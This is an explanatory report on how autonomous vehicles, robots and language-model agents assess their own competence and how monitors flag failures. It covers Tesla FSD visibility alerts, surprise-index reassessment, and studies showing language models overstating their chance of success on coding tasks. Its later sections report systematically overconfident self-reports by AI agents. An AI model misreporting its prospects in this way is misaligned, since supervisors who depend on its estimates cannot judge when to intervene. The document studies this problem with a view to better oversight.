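Christopher Kuhn and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, working with BMW, trained a neural network to predict disengagements, in which a test driver has to take over from the automated car. They had recordings of about 2,500 disengagements, and the network learned from camera images and data about the car's state, such as its speed and steering, in the seconds before each one. They reported that it could predict a disengagement up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy of more than 85 per cent. The method doesn't need access to the inner workings of the driving software, so it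 could in principle work with another manufacturer's car.

Such a predictor learns different things depending on whether the car or the driver ended the automated driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, in which the car detects a problem and hands over, from active ones, in which the car detects nothing and the driver intervenes. A predictor trained only on passive disengagements learns when the car's existing alarms will go off. Active disengagements reveal failures that those alarms miss, but they depend on the driver's judgement, and some drivers intervene when the car would have coped. The paper also predicts that as the software improves, drivers will become less able to intervene when they need to, so some of the failures that matter most may never enter the data.

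Failures also get harder to collect as an agent improves. If it fails on 2 per cent of its runs, 5,000 runs yield about 100 examples. If it fails once in 10,000 runs, collecting that many takes about a million runs, and by then the developers have probably changed the software. Conlon and colleagues note that examples of poor behaviour may be difficult or impossible to get in many real applications.

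Chen Xu and colleagues introduced FAIL-Detect in 2025 to detect failures in robots that learn by imitation, without training on examples of failure. It reduces the robot's observations and planned actions to a single score that tends to rise when something is wrong. It then uses conformal prediction on successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of the task. Of the scores the researchers compared, learned ones were generally the most effective, especially one that estimates how typical an observation is. The method detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors, but it has trouble with failures that look normal because it detects only unusual situations.

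SAFE, by Qiao Gu and colleagues (2025), learns from both successful and failed runs of several tasks. It computes a failure score from the internal activity of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Gu and colleagues tested it on tasks left out of its training, in simulation and on real robots. A single detector for many tasks is more practical for a robot that does many jobs, since separate detectors would need failures from each job. But SAFE requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed system may not have.

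Thresholds calibrated on successful runs limit false alarms but do not guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures. If runs are exchangeable and α = 0.05, at most 5 per cent of successful runs trigger an alarm on average, even if the monitor's score is useless for detecting failures. To guarantee that the monitor catches 95 per cent of failures, researchers would have to calibrate the threshold on at least 19 failed runs and assume that future failures will be similar.

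### How often an alarm is right

A monitor's value also depends on how often the agent fails. The table covers 1,000 runs with a monitor that catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of successes.

| Runs that fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Runs without an alarm that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
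| 10% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 360 | 40 | 30 | 92% | 6.6% |

With a dependable agent, nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false, and a supervisor may start to ignore them. As tasks approach the competency boundary, the same monitor's alarms become much more likely to be correct. But the absence of an alarm becomes less reassuring, because the share of unflagged runs that fail rises about thirtyfold from the first row to the last.

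A predictor with high accuracy can still raise many false alarms when disengagements are rare. If one stretch of driving in 100 ended in a disengagement, a predictor that caught 85 per cent of disengagements and was right about 85 per cent of ordinary stretches would be right in only about 5 per cent of its warnings.

Changing the monitor's alarm threshold reduces either false alarms or missed failures but increases the other. If the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, reducing false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent of successful runs also reduces the share of failures caught from 90 to 73 per cent. If 2 per cent of runs fail, about 60 per cent of alarms are correct at the stricter threshold, but the monitor misses more than five failures in every 1,000 runs instead of two.

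A monitor that checks continuously has many more chances to be wrong than one that checks only once. If a monitor has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each second, independent from second to second, it has a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten minutes. Designers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate over whole runs.

Adding a second monitor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If either can trigger the alarm, two independent monitors of the kind in the table would catch 99 per cent of failures and raise false alarms on almost 10 per cent of successes. If both rely on the same blinded camera, the second may catch no failures that the first misses.

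### When to hand over

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a better decision. If p is the chance of failure, L the loss from a failure and C the cost of help, and if help always prevents the loss, the agent should hand over when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose the agent loses 1,000 points for each lost truckload and 50 for each call to a human driver. It should then ask for help whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5 per cent. The table shows the total points lost over 1,000 runs with the same monitor as before.

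| Runs that fail | Never ask | Always ask | Ask only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 5,350 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 16,750 |
| 40% | 400,000 | 50,000 | 59,500 |

When 2 per cent of runs fail, the monitor is worth having even though most of its alarms are false, because a false alarm loses 50 points and a missed failure loses 1,000. When 40 per cent fail, the company does better to ask for help every time, because even a run without an alarm has a 6.6 per cent chance of failure, above the 5 per cent threshold for asking. Applying this threshold requires a calibrated probability of failure, not just a correct ranking of runs. The threshold also depends on a fixed penalty for asking, but many simultaneous requests can overwhelm the helpers.

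If help prevents the loss only with probability h, the threshold becomes C/(hL). If a warning comes so late that a person can prevent only one failure in five, the threshold in this example rises from 5 to 25 per cent, and an alarm that is right 27 per cent of the time is barely worth answering.

An early warning can prevent more failures than a more accurate but later one. A monitor that warns a driver seven seconds ahead might catch only 60 per cent of failures, but if the driver can prevent 95 per cent of those, they avoid 57 per cent of all failures. A monitor that waits until one second before the failure might catch 95 per cent, but if the driver can prevent only 20 per cent of those, they avoid just 19 per cent.

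On a motorway, the warning time a driver needs depends on the car's stopping distance. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 45 metres while its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then another 64 metres while braking at 7 m/s². To stop before a stationary vehicle, the driver therefore needs a warning at least 109 metres away, which is 3.6 seconds at that speed. With only one second's warning, the car would hit the vehicle before the driver started braking.

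If fog limits the view to 60 metres, detecting an obstacle the moment it becomes visible to the camera is too late at that speed. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, by warning the driver earlier or slowing the car. At about 73 km/h, the driver could stop within 60 metres.

### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's driving software gives such warnings. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes the car, but a human driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced a program to detect when the cameras could not see well enough.

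NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

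Tesla began developing an update to the detection program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation, it did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The closing document also mentions Tesla's claim, on an earnings call in April 2025, that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance from glare.

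Nine crashes can't show how good the detector is. NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, so they exclude cases where a timely warning prevented a crash, and they don't include a count of false alarms. The number of failures is also uncertain, because gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA has since asked Tesla for much of the missing information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, requests the thresholds of two versions of the detector, with counts of their correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where they correctly stayed silent. The agency also asks how long each stage takes, from when an obstruction comes into view to the alert and the handover, and which reduced-visibility conditions the software cannot recognise.

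Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. The agency asks how Tesla has reduced false detections and unnecessary braking since April 2023, and whether the software now misses more real cases. It also asks what evidence supported Tesla's 2024 decision to change its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes drivers more likely to miss a real warning.

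The letter suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the software had reached its limits or that they had to act. It lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes such a claim may take longer than the 1.5 seconds assumed above to react, and a sleeping driver may not react at all. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash in California on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the software was active or that poor visibility played a part.

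Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was still under way in October, and NHTSA was also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

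## Self-assessment by agents that plan with a model

In the Tesla crashes, warnings came late or not at all. An agent that plans with a model of the world can produce a warning before it starts, by simulating the task many times and comparing the results with the competency standard. The doughnut truck's agent already uses such a model to choose its route.

Israelsen and colleagues call this kind of self-assessment "machine self-confidence". In earlier work under that name, designers entered the confidence levels by hand for each system. The newer framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, calculates them from numbers the planner already produces. It has five factors because an agent can fall short for different reasons that need different remedies.

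| Factor | Question | A change that should lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the user's intent | Does the agent's version of the task match what the user wants? | The agent has to infer the rewards from an ambiguous instruction |
| Model validity | Do the model's predictions match what happens? | The model describes time and space more coarsely |
| Solver quality | Does the planning method find a good enough policy? | The planner has time for fewer samples |
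| Expected outcomes | Are the likely results good enough, even with a good plan? | The truck has to make a stop far from its destination |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks turn out? | Earlier runs on the same roads went badly |

Researchers have fully implemented only the factors for solver quality and expected outcomes. They have also built a working check of model validity, but the other two factors, alignment and past experience, remain mostly ideas. To assess alignment, an agent would have to determine whether its states, actions and rewards cover everything the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for doing this. Past experience could reveal things the designers never considered. For example, if fuel became expensive, the gang might stop chasing trucks and ambush them instead, and another company's trucks might encounter this first.

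### Scoring the likely outcomes

To score the expected outcomes, the agent simulates the task many times with its chosen policy. Let z be the result of one run, such as its total points, and z* the result the evaluator requires. The upper partial moment, UPM, is the average gain above z*, counting a run that falls short as zero. The lower partial moment, LPM, is the average shortfall below z*, counting a run that meets the requirement as zero. In symbols,

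UPM = E[max(z − z*, 0)] and LPM = E[max(z* − z, 0)],

where E is the average over all runs. The ratio R = UPM/LPM can be anything from zero to infinity. To put it on a scale from −1 to 1, Israelsen and colleagues apply a logistic curve to its logarithm:

score = 2/(1 + exp(−ln R)) − 1 = (R − 1)/(R + 1) = (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM).

Suppose the truck has a 70 per cent chance of finishing with +10 points and a 30 per cent chance of finishing with −20, and the requirement is 0. UPM is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and LPM is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the score is 1/13, or 0.08. If the evaluator raises the requirement to 5, UPM falls to 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and LPM rises to 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. The score falls to −4/11, or −0.36, although the agent and its task have not changed.

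The numerator, UPM − LPM, equals the average result minus the requirement. The denominator equals the average distance between the result and the requirement, in either direction. The score is therefore a margin divided by a measure of spread, like the quantity that determined the chance of failure when sight distance and stopping distance were both uncertain.

The score depends on the size of each gain or shortfall, so it is not a probability of success. In the example, the truck meets the requirement 70 per cent of the time in both cases, but its scores differ. A more general version raises each gain or shortfall to a power α before averaging. With α = 0, only the frequency of success matters, and with α = 2, large misses count for much more.

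| Requirement | Chance of meeting it | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| 5 points | 70% | 0.40 | −0.36 | −0.83 |

Israelsen and colleagues mostly use α = 1, because an average gain and an average shortfall are easy to understand. They recommend α = 0 for tasks that either succeed or fail. They don't use the planner's expected reward as the score, because an average doesn't show how bad the worst runs are. Designers also tend to adjust rewards until the agent behaves well, so the point totals may mean little to a supervisor.

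A single score doesn't show how much the agent could gain or lose. It is 0 whether the agent has equal chances of gaining or losing 1 point or equal chances of gaining or losing 1,000. A perfect score of 1 means only that no simulated run fell short. An agent that fails a task one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no failures in ten simulations and giving itself a perfect score.

### Checking the planner

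A low outcome score doesn't show what is wrong. The unconverged policy that failed on the easiest road network scored −1, and a supervisor could easily have blamed the roads rather than the policy.

Solver quality is meant to distinguish these cases. Ideally, the agent would compare its policy with the best possible one, but if it had that policy it wouldn't need an approximation. Israelsen and colleagues instead use a "trusted solver", a planner with more time, memory or computing power than the truck has. Before deployment, the trusted solver plans a large set of training tasks, and simulations measure the rewards its policies earn. A "surrogate" model then learns to predict the average and spread of those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions. On a new task, the agent simulates its own policy and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction, so it doesn't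 have to run the trusted solver.

The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. For bell curves of equal width, it is 0.34 if their centres are one standard deviation apart and 0.63 if they are two apart. The distance doesn't show which planner did better, so the method also records which has the higher average reward. It also shrinks differences that are small compared with the range of rewards in the training tasks. Otherwise, two planners that reliably earned 1 point and 2 points would look completely different, even if rewards on other tasks ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. The final score is 1 if the two planners are equally good, close to 0 if the agent's planner is much worse, and close to 2 if it is much better.

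The score depends heavily on the chosen range. In one invented example, the same pair of distributions scored 0.667 with a range of 5 points and 0.002 with a range of 0.05.

Israelsen and colleagues tested the method on planners that sample possible futures up to a fixed number of steps ahead. On a network of 13 junctions, the trusted planner looked nine steps ahead. Planners that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well, and those that looked one to three did much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead came close. Planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead, about enough on the small network, did very poorly on the large one.

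Surprisingly, on the large network, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. The researchers suggest that the planners that looked further ahead could foresee enough danger to make the truck wait, which lost points at every step.

These two tests compared simulated rewards directly. For the next two, the researchers trained a surrogate on 341 random road networks, with a trusted planner that looked eight steps ahead. When the truck followed its steering 75 per cent of the time, a planner that looked three steps ahead did slightly worse than the trusted planner, and one that looked one step ahead did much worse. At 25 per cent, the three-step planner did slightly better than the trusted planner and the one-step planner only moderately worse. This is plausible, since planning far ahead is less useful when the truck usually goes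 somewhere else. The surrogate also predicted that the trusted planner's results would be erratic when the truck followed its steering less than 90 per cent of the time, so the trusted planner was a poor benchmark for such tasks.

The method describes each set of rewards by its average and standard deviation, as if the rewards followed a bell curve. But the truck's rewards usually form two clusters, one for arrival and one for capture. The method would not distinguish a policy that gains or loses 1,000 points with equal probability from one whose rewards form a bell curve around zero with the same standard deviation.

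### Noticing when the model is wrong

Both scores take the agent's model for granted. To test the model during a task, Conlon and colleagues use the surprise index, which is the total probability of every observation that the model considers less likely than the actual one:

SI(e) = sum of P(e′) over all e′ with P(e′) < P(e).

A value near 0 means the observation was very surprising. Suppose the model gives a 60 per cent chance that the robot will see no craters at its next position, 25 per cent for one, 11 per cent for two and 4 per cent for three. The index is 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15 if the robot sees one crater, and 0.04 if it sees two.

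Simulating a whole task can be slow, so the robot does it again only when an observation is surprising. The procedure, called event-triggered assessment, has five steps:

1. Before starting, the agent simulates the task and stores a prediction for each monitored quantity at every time step.
2. It calculates an outcome score from the same simulations and reports it.
3. At each time step, it compares its observations with the stored predictions and takes the lowest surprise index.
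4. If that index falls below 0.05, the agent simulates the rest of the task from its current state, including any obstacles it has just discovered. It then replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score.
5. Otherwise, it continues without reassessing.

A threshold of 0.05 produces many unnecessary reassessments. If the model is correct and a monitored quantity varies continuously, its index falls below 0.05 on 5 per cent of steps. Over 50 independent steps, there is a 92 per cent chance of at least one false trigger. A false trigger matters less than a false alarm to a supervisor. It mostly wastes computing time, because a new simulation with a correct model should give a similar score.

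In the simulated delivery tests, the robot had a choice of three destinations and could see craters and dust up to ten squares away. It monitored how many of each were in view, so it could often reassess before hitting anything. Conlon and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the destination, with 100 attempts each. The robot chose at random, chose the destination with the best score at the start, or started with the best-scoring destination and reconsidered after a surprise. When the map stayed accurate, both kinds of assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between them. When the obstacles moved during the run, reassessing led to more deliveries than either alternative.

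That comparison doesn't show how much the surprise test itself helped, because the winning robot was also the only one that could change its destination. A robot that reassessed at fixed intervals might have done as well, though it would have needed more computing.

The second experiment used a single destination. In half of the 200 runs, obstacles appeared at step 10 and disappeared at step 30, and in the other half the order was reversed. The robot's score fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. A supervisor could therefore use the score to decide when to give the robot more freedom, as well as when to take over.

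Checking one step at a time can miss a small, persistent error. Suppose each of 20 successive observations is 1.5 standard deviations from its prediction, and the model treats the errors as independent. The index is 0.13 at every step, so it never triggers a reassessment. An index for all 20 observations together would be about 0.001.

*Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for this cumulative index when the observations follow a joint bell-curve distribution. Ratheesh and colleagues tested it on a simulated spacecraft that had to hold a particular orbit. When the spacecraft followed its expected path and its sensor was as accurate as the model assumed, the index averaged 0.5. The index fell towards 0 when the sensor was less accurate and rose towards 1 when it was more accurate. It also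 fell as the spacecraft drifted off course. Calculating the index over long periods takes a lot of computation, because the formula accounts for how every measurement relates to every other.

### Tests on a simulated and a physical robot

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal within 60 seconds of driving. The robot used a detailed simulator as its model and monitored its own position in three dimensions. In simulated trials, the researchers put a patch of difficult ground or a wall in its path and ran each condition 20 times. The lowest surprise index at each step averaged 0.88 when the model included the difficult ground and 0.16 when it didn't. It averaged 0.08 when the model didn't include the wall.

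The figure of 0.88 is suspiciously high, because the lowest of three independent indices would average 0.25 if the model's uncertainty were correct. The simulator therefore probably overstated how much the robot's position would vary, which makes real errors look less surprising. In a further experiment, the researchers set a minimum standard deviation of 1 metre for the predictions to keep the model from being overconfident. The robot would then have to be about 2 metres from its predicted position before the index fell below 0.05, in a test area of only 4 by 10 metres.

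That experiment compared seven thresholds from 0 to 1. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which made the score more accurate but took more computing time. Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds, while each reassessment took about 46 seconds, even with only ten simulated runs. Reassessing every second would take about 46 minutes of computing for each minute of driving.

"Accurate" here meant close to the score the robot would have given by reassessing at every step. Since both scores came from the same simulator, the experiment shows how well occasional self-assessment approximates constant self-assessment, but not how well either predicts success. The paper's formula for the score also appears to contain a misprint. It applies the logistic curve to UPM/LPM instead of to the logarithm of that ratio, so it could never give a score below 0.5, but the robot's score fell almost to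 zero at the wall.

The researchers repeated the first experiment's three conditions with a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, using uneven sandbags as the difficult ground and a cardboard box as the wall. They concluded that the surprise check could respond to unexpected observations. But the robot got its position from a motion-capture system and identified obstacles by the tags on them. These aids kept the test focused on the assessment method, but they removed most of the perception errors a robot would face outdoors.

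### Whether the reports help people

An accurate self-assessment does not always help the person who receives it. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested this online with 155 people. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a partly hidden map and could drive it manually, let it drive itself or abort the task. The run failed if the robot fell into a crater. On some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in advance, for example that it had "good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some participants received reports based on 100 simulations, and others received ones chosen at random.

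Participants failed less often with simulation-based reports than with no report, but they also aborted more often. They lost 3 of the 5 points available for each task if they aborted, and all 5 if they failed. For someone choosing only between the robot's own driving and an abort, aborting was therefore better if the chance of failure exceeded 60 per cent. Some participants may have aborted runs that would have succeeded, so the lower failure rate alone doesn't show that they made better decisions.

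The statistical test treated 904 runs as independent, although each participant completed several, so the result is less certain than it appears. The test also excluded the random reports, so it can't show whether people benefited from accurate information or became more cautious because they saw any report at all.

Trust in the robot was slightly higher with simulation-based reports, but the difference was not statistically significant. How well the robot drove had a much larger effect on trust. This is reasonable, since a report that the robot will probably fail shouldn't make people trust it more.

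Israelsen and colleagues describe a study of 255 people that gives the clearest evidence that reports improve decisions. Participants saw maps of doughnut deliveries and chose whether to authorise or cancel each one. They earned money for each successful delivery, with a large penalty if a gang caught a truck they had authorised and a small one for cancelling. Those who saw both the outcome and solver-quality reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. This is more convincing than a fall in failures, because participants couldn't achieve it just by cancelling more often.

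Israelsen and colleagues say two other studies had similar findings. One also compared the reports with random ones. The other is the 2024 work on the physical robot, but Conlon and colleagues call the part with a human supervisor a small demonstration, so that part is weak evidence about people's decisions in general.

Online participants could also give each decision their full attention, which a real supervisor often can't. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a more demanding study in which participants monitored a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. They decided whether to act on its alerts while also checking the labels it gave to objects in its photographs.

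### Judging an agent by its own model

The main objection to this kind of self-assessment is that the agent calculates its score with the same model that may be wrong. If the truck's model doesn't include ice, simulated trucks never skid, and the score for an icy road will be too high. Running more simulations would make the score more precise without correcting the error. Israelsen and colleagues compare the problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes.

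The researchers point to two safeguards in the framework. The evaluator sets the standard, so the agent can't improve its score by lowering that standard. And when model validity or solver quality is rated low, the supervisor knows not to rely on the outcome score. But they acknowledge that these safeguards are limited, because most of the data still comes from the agent's own simulations.

The surprise index is a stronger answer because it compares the model's predictions with real observations. On an icy road, the truck's position would differ from the prediction at the first skid. That may be soon enough if the truck is moving slowly on an empty road. But if the gang is waiting around a corner, the truck may observe nothing surprising until the robbery starts.

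The index also covers only what the designers chose to monitor and the sensors can measure. A robot that tracks only its position won't detect an overheating processor until the overheating affects its movements. If a faulty sensor supplies both the starting point for the predictions and the later observations, the two may agree and both be wrong.

Even when the index reveals an error, the agent may not be able to correct its model. In the first of the 2024 experiments, the robot couldn't sense the difficult ground directly. It could detect that it was falling behind, but a new simulation would still have included only normal ground ahead. For the experiment on thresholds, Conlon and colleagues gave the robot a sensor that could recognise the difficult ground and add it to the model. The improved scores in that experiment therefore depended on the robot identifying the cause of the error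 as well as detecting it.

Comparing forecasts with actual results would provide a check that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the agent's simulations give it a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard, but it fails on four of its first ten runs. If the forecast were right, it would fail at least that often only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so a supervisor would have good reason to distrust the model even without knowing what was missing from it. However, the agent has to fail several times first, which may be acceptable when it is carrying doughnuts but not when it is carrying passengers.

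## Self-assessment by language-model agents

A planner with a model of the world can estimate its chance of success by simulating a task repeatedly and counting the successes. A language-model agent usually has no separate model to run, so the simplest way to get a forecast is to ask it for a probability. Early results with single questions were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters could often predict which questions they would answer correctly.

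In one test, models answered questions and then gave the probability that their own answers were true. Answers that the largest model rated above 50 per cent were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. In a second test, researchers trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would get the answer right. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share of correct ones as the target.

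When the largest model was trained only on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on short Python programs and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Calibration carried over less well. On arithmetic, the model ranked questions very accurately, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.19. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training reduced that score to 0.04.

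Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model might predict its own successes by learning only how hard questions are in general. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions seemed to depend partly on information specific to the model.

### From one answer to many actions

Whether a model can answer a trivia question depends mostly on what it has already learned. An agent's success on a task also depends on files it hasn't opened yet, the results its tools will return and its own later choices, so it lacks much of the relevant information when it predicts whether it will succeed.

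Small errors in self-assessment grow with the length of the task. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of its steps right but estimates that it gets 99.5 per cent right. If one mistake ruins the task, the agent will predict a 61 per cent chance of completing 100 steps, when the real chance is 37 per cent.

Models also have trouble predicting their own behaviour. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models could anticipate features of their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a request. Even the most capable models struggled, and larger models were not consistently better. When asked to write a multiple-choice question they would probably get wrong, nearly all the models wrote factual questions they could clearly answer. The request was strange, because a model that can write a question and its answer should be able to answer it, but none of the models objected.

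### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts of success at several points in a programming task. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software averaging 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the software but not run it.

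Before the work began, the assessor saw only the task and the existing software. During the work, it read the record so far at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. In a second version of this final review, it had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model (actual success) | When the assessor made its estimate | Average estimate | AUROC (95% interval, where given) | Calibration error | Brier score |
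|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
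| | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All three models' estimates of success were far higher than their actual success rates. The estimates also separated successes from failures poorly. Only one of the seven intervals lies clearly above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Before the work, Gemini gave nearly every task an estimate close to 100 per cent, so its estimates could differ little between successes and failures.

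For every model, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences are small and could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's estimate of success. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the assessor estimated a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting. After seeing the change, it estimated 82 per cent, but the change failed.

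Confidence usually fell during the work, a decline the researchers call "cold feet". Claude's average estimate went from 58 to 37 to 17 per cent over the three checkpoints, and GPT's from 67 to 63 to 47. These falls barely predicted the result, because the average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within five percentage points of each other. The only statistically significant pattern was that Claude's confidence fell further on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points).

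Claude's calibration error was lowest halfway through the work, at 0.19, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The calibration error was low because Claude's average estimate was falling and was then close to the true success rate.

### Lower estimates and better estimates

Lowering every estimate of success can improve an overconfident agent's calibration, but it helps a supervisor decide which tasks to check only if the estimates fall further on failures than on successes. When Kaddour and colleagues instructed GPT to look for bugs, its estimates fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction only made it more pessimistic. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that adjusts estimates to fit known results, reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

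The other two models may have gained some information from searching for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, though with so few successes either gap could be due to chance. One failed change to the Open Library website shows how a bug search can help. The change added a missing field in one place, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave it 25 per cent. Bug searches cost 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for ordinary reviews.

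Giving every task the same probability, equal to the model's actual success rate, would have produced better Brier scores than any of the estimates in the table: 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. This method would need past results to find the success rates, but no information about individual tasks.

Lowering all of a model's estimates of its chance of success can still improve its decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for an incorrect one. The models could solve half the tasks on average. Before each contract, a model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it learned the result.

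GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. To see how this is possible, suppose a model estimates a 90 per cent chance of success on every task it can do and 70 per cent on every task it can't. Any estimate above 50 per cent justifies accepting, so it accepts everything and breaks even. If it lowers all its estimates by 30 points, to 60 and 40 per cent, it accepts only the tasks it can do, even though its estimates distinguish them from the others no better than before.

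The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities of success, so their poor decisions came mostly from setting those probabilities too high. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed on more than half the tasks.

Barkan and colleagues also tested agents on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, asking for an estimate after each of up to 70 tool calls. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, the opposite of the "cold feet" that Kaddour and colleagues found. Here each agent judged its own work in progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent read the record. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results.

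Only four of the ten models tested gave estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after their first tool call, and reasoning models did no better than others. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked. The Sonnet models improved at first, then became worse than at the start as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail. On a separate set of 1,140 short programming tasks, more capable models assessed themselves better only within the Claude family.

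Both studies used models available by February 2026, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.5 did best in Cheng and colleagues' test of infeasible tasks, but models only had to decide whether to stop or continue, so the result doesn't show whether its probability estimates would be accurate.

### Training an agent on its own results

The models in these studies had not been specially trained to predict their own success as agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested whether such training helps. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in three text-based simulations: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). At every step, the model chose an action and stated the probability, as a percentage, that the whole attempt would succeed.

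The main form of training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times.
2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and that result becomes the label for every step of the attempt.
3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence stated at that step. This is 1 minus the Brier score for a single forecast.
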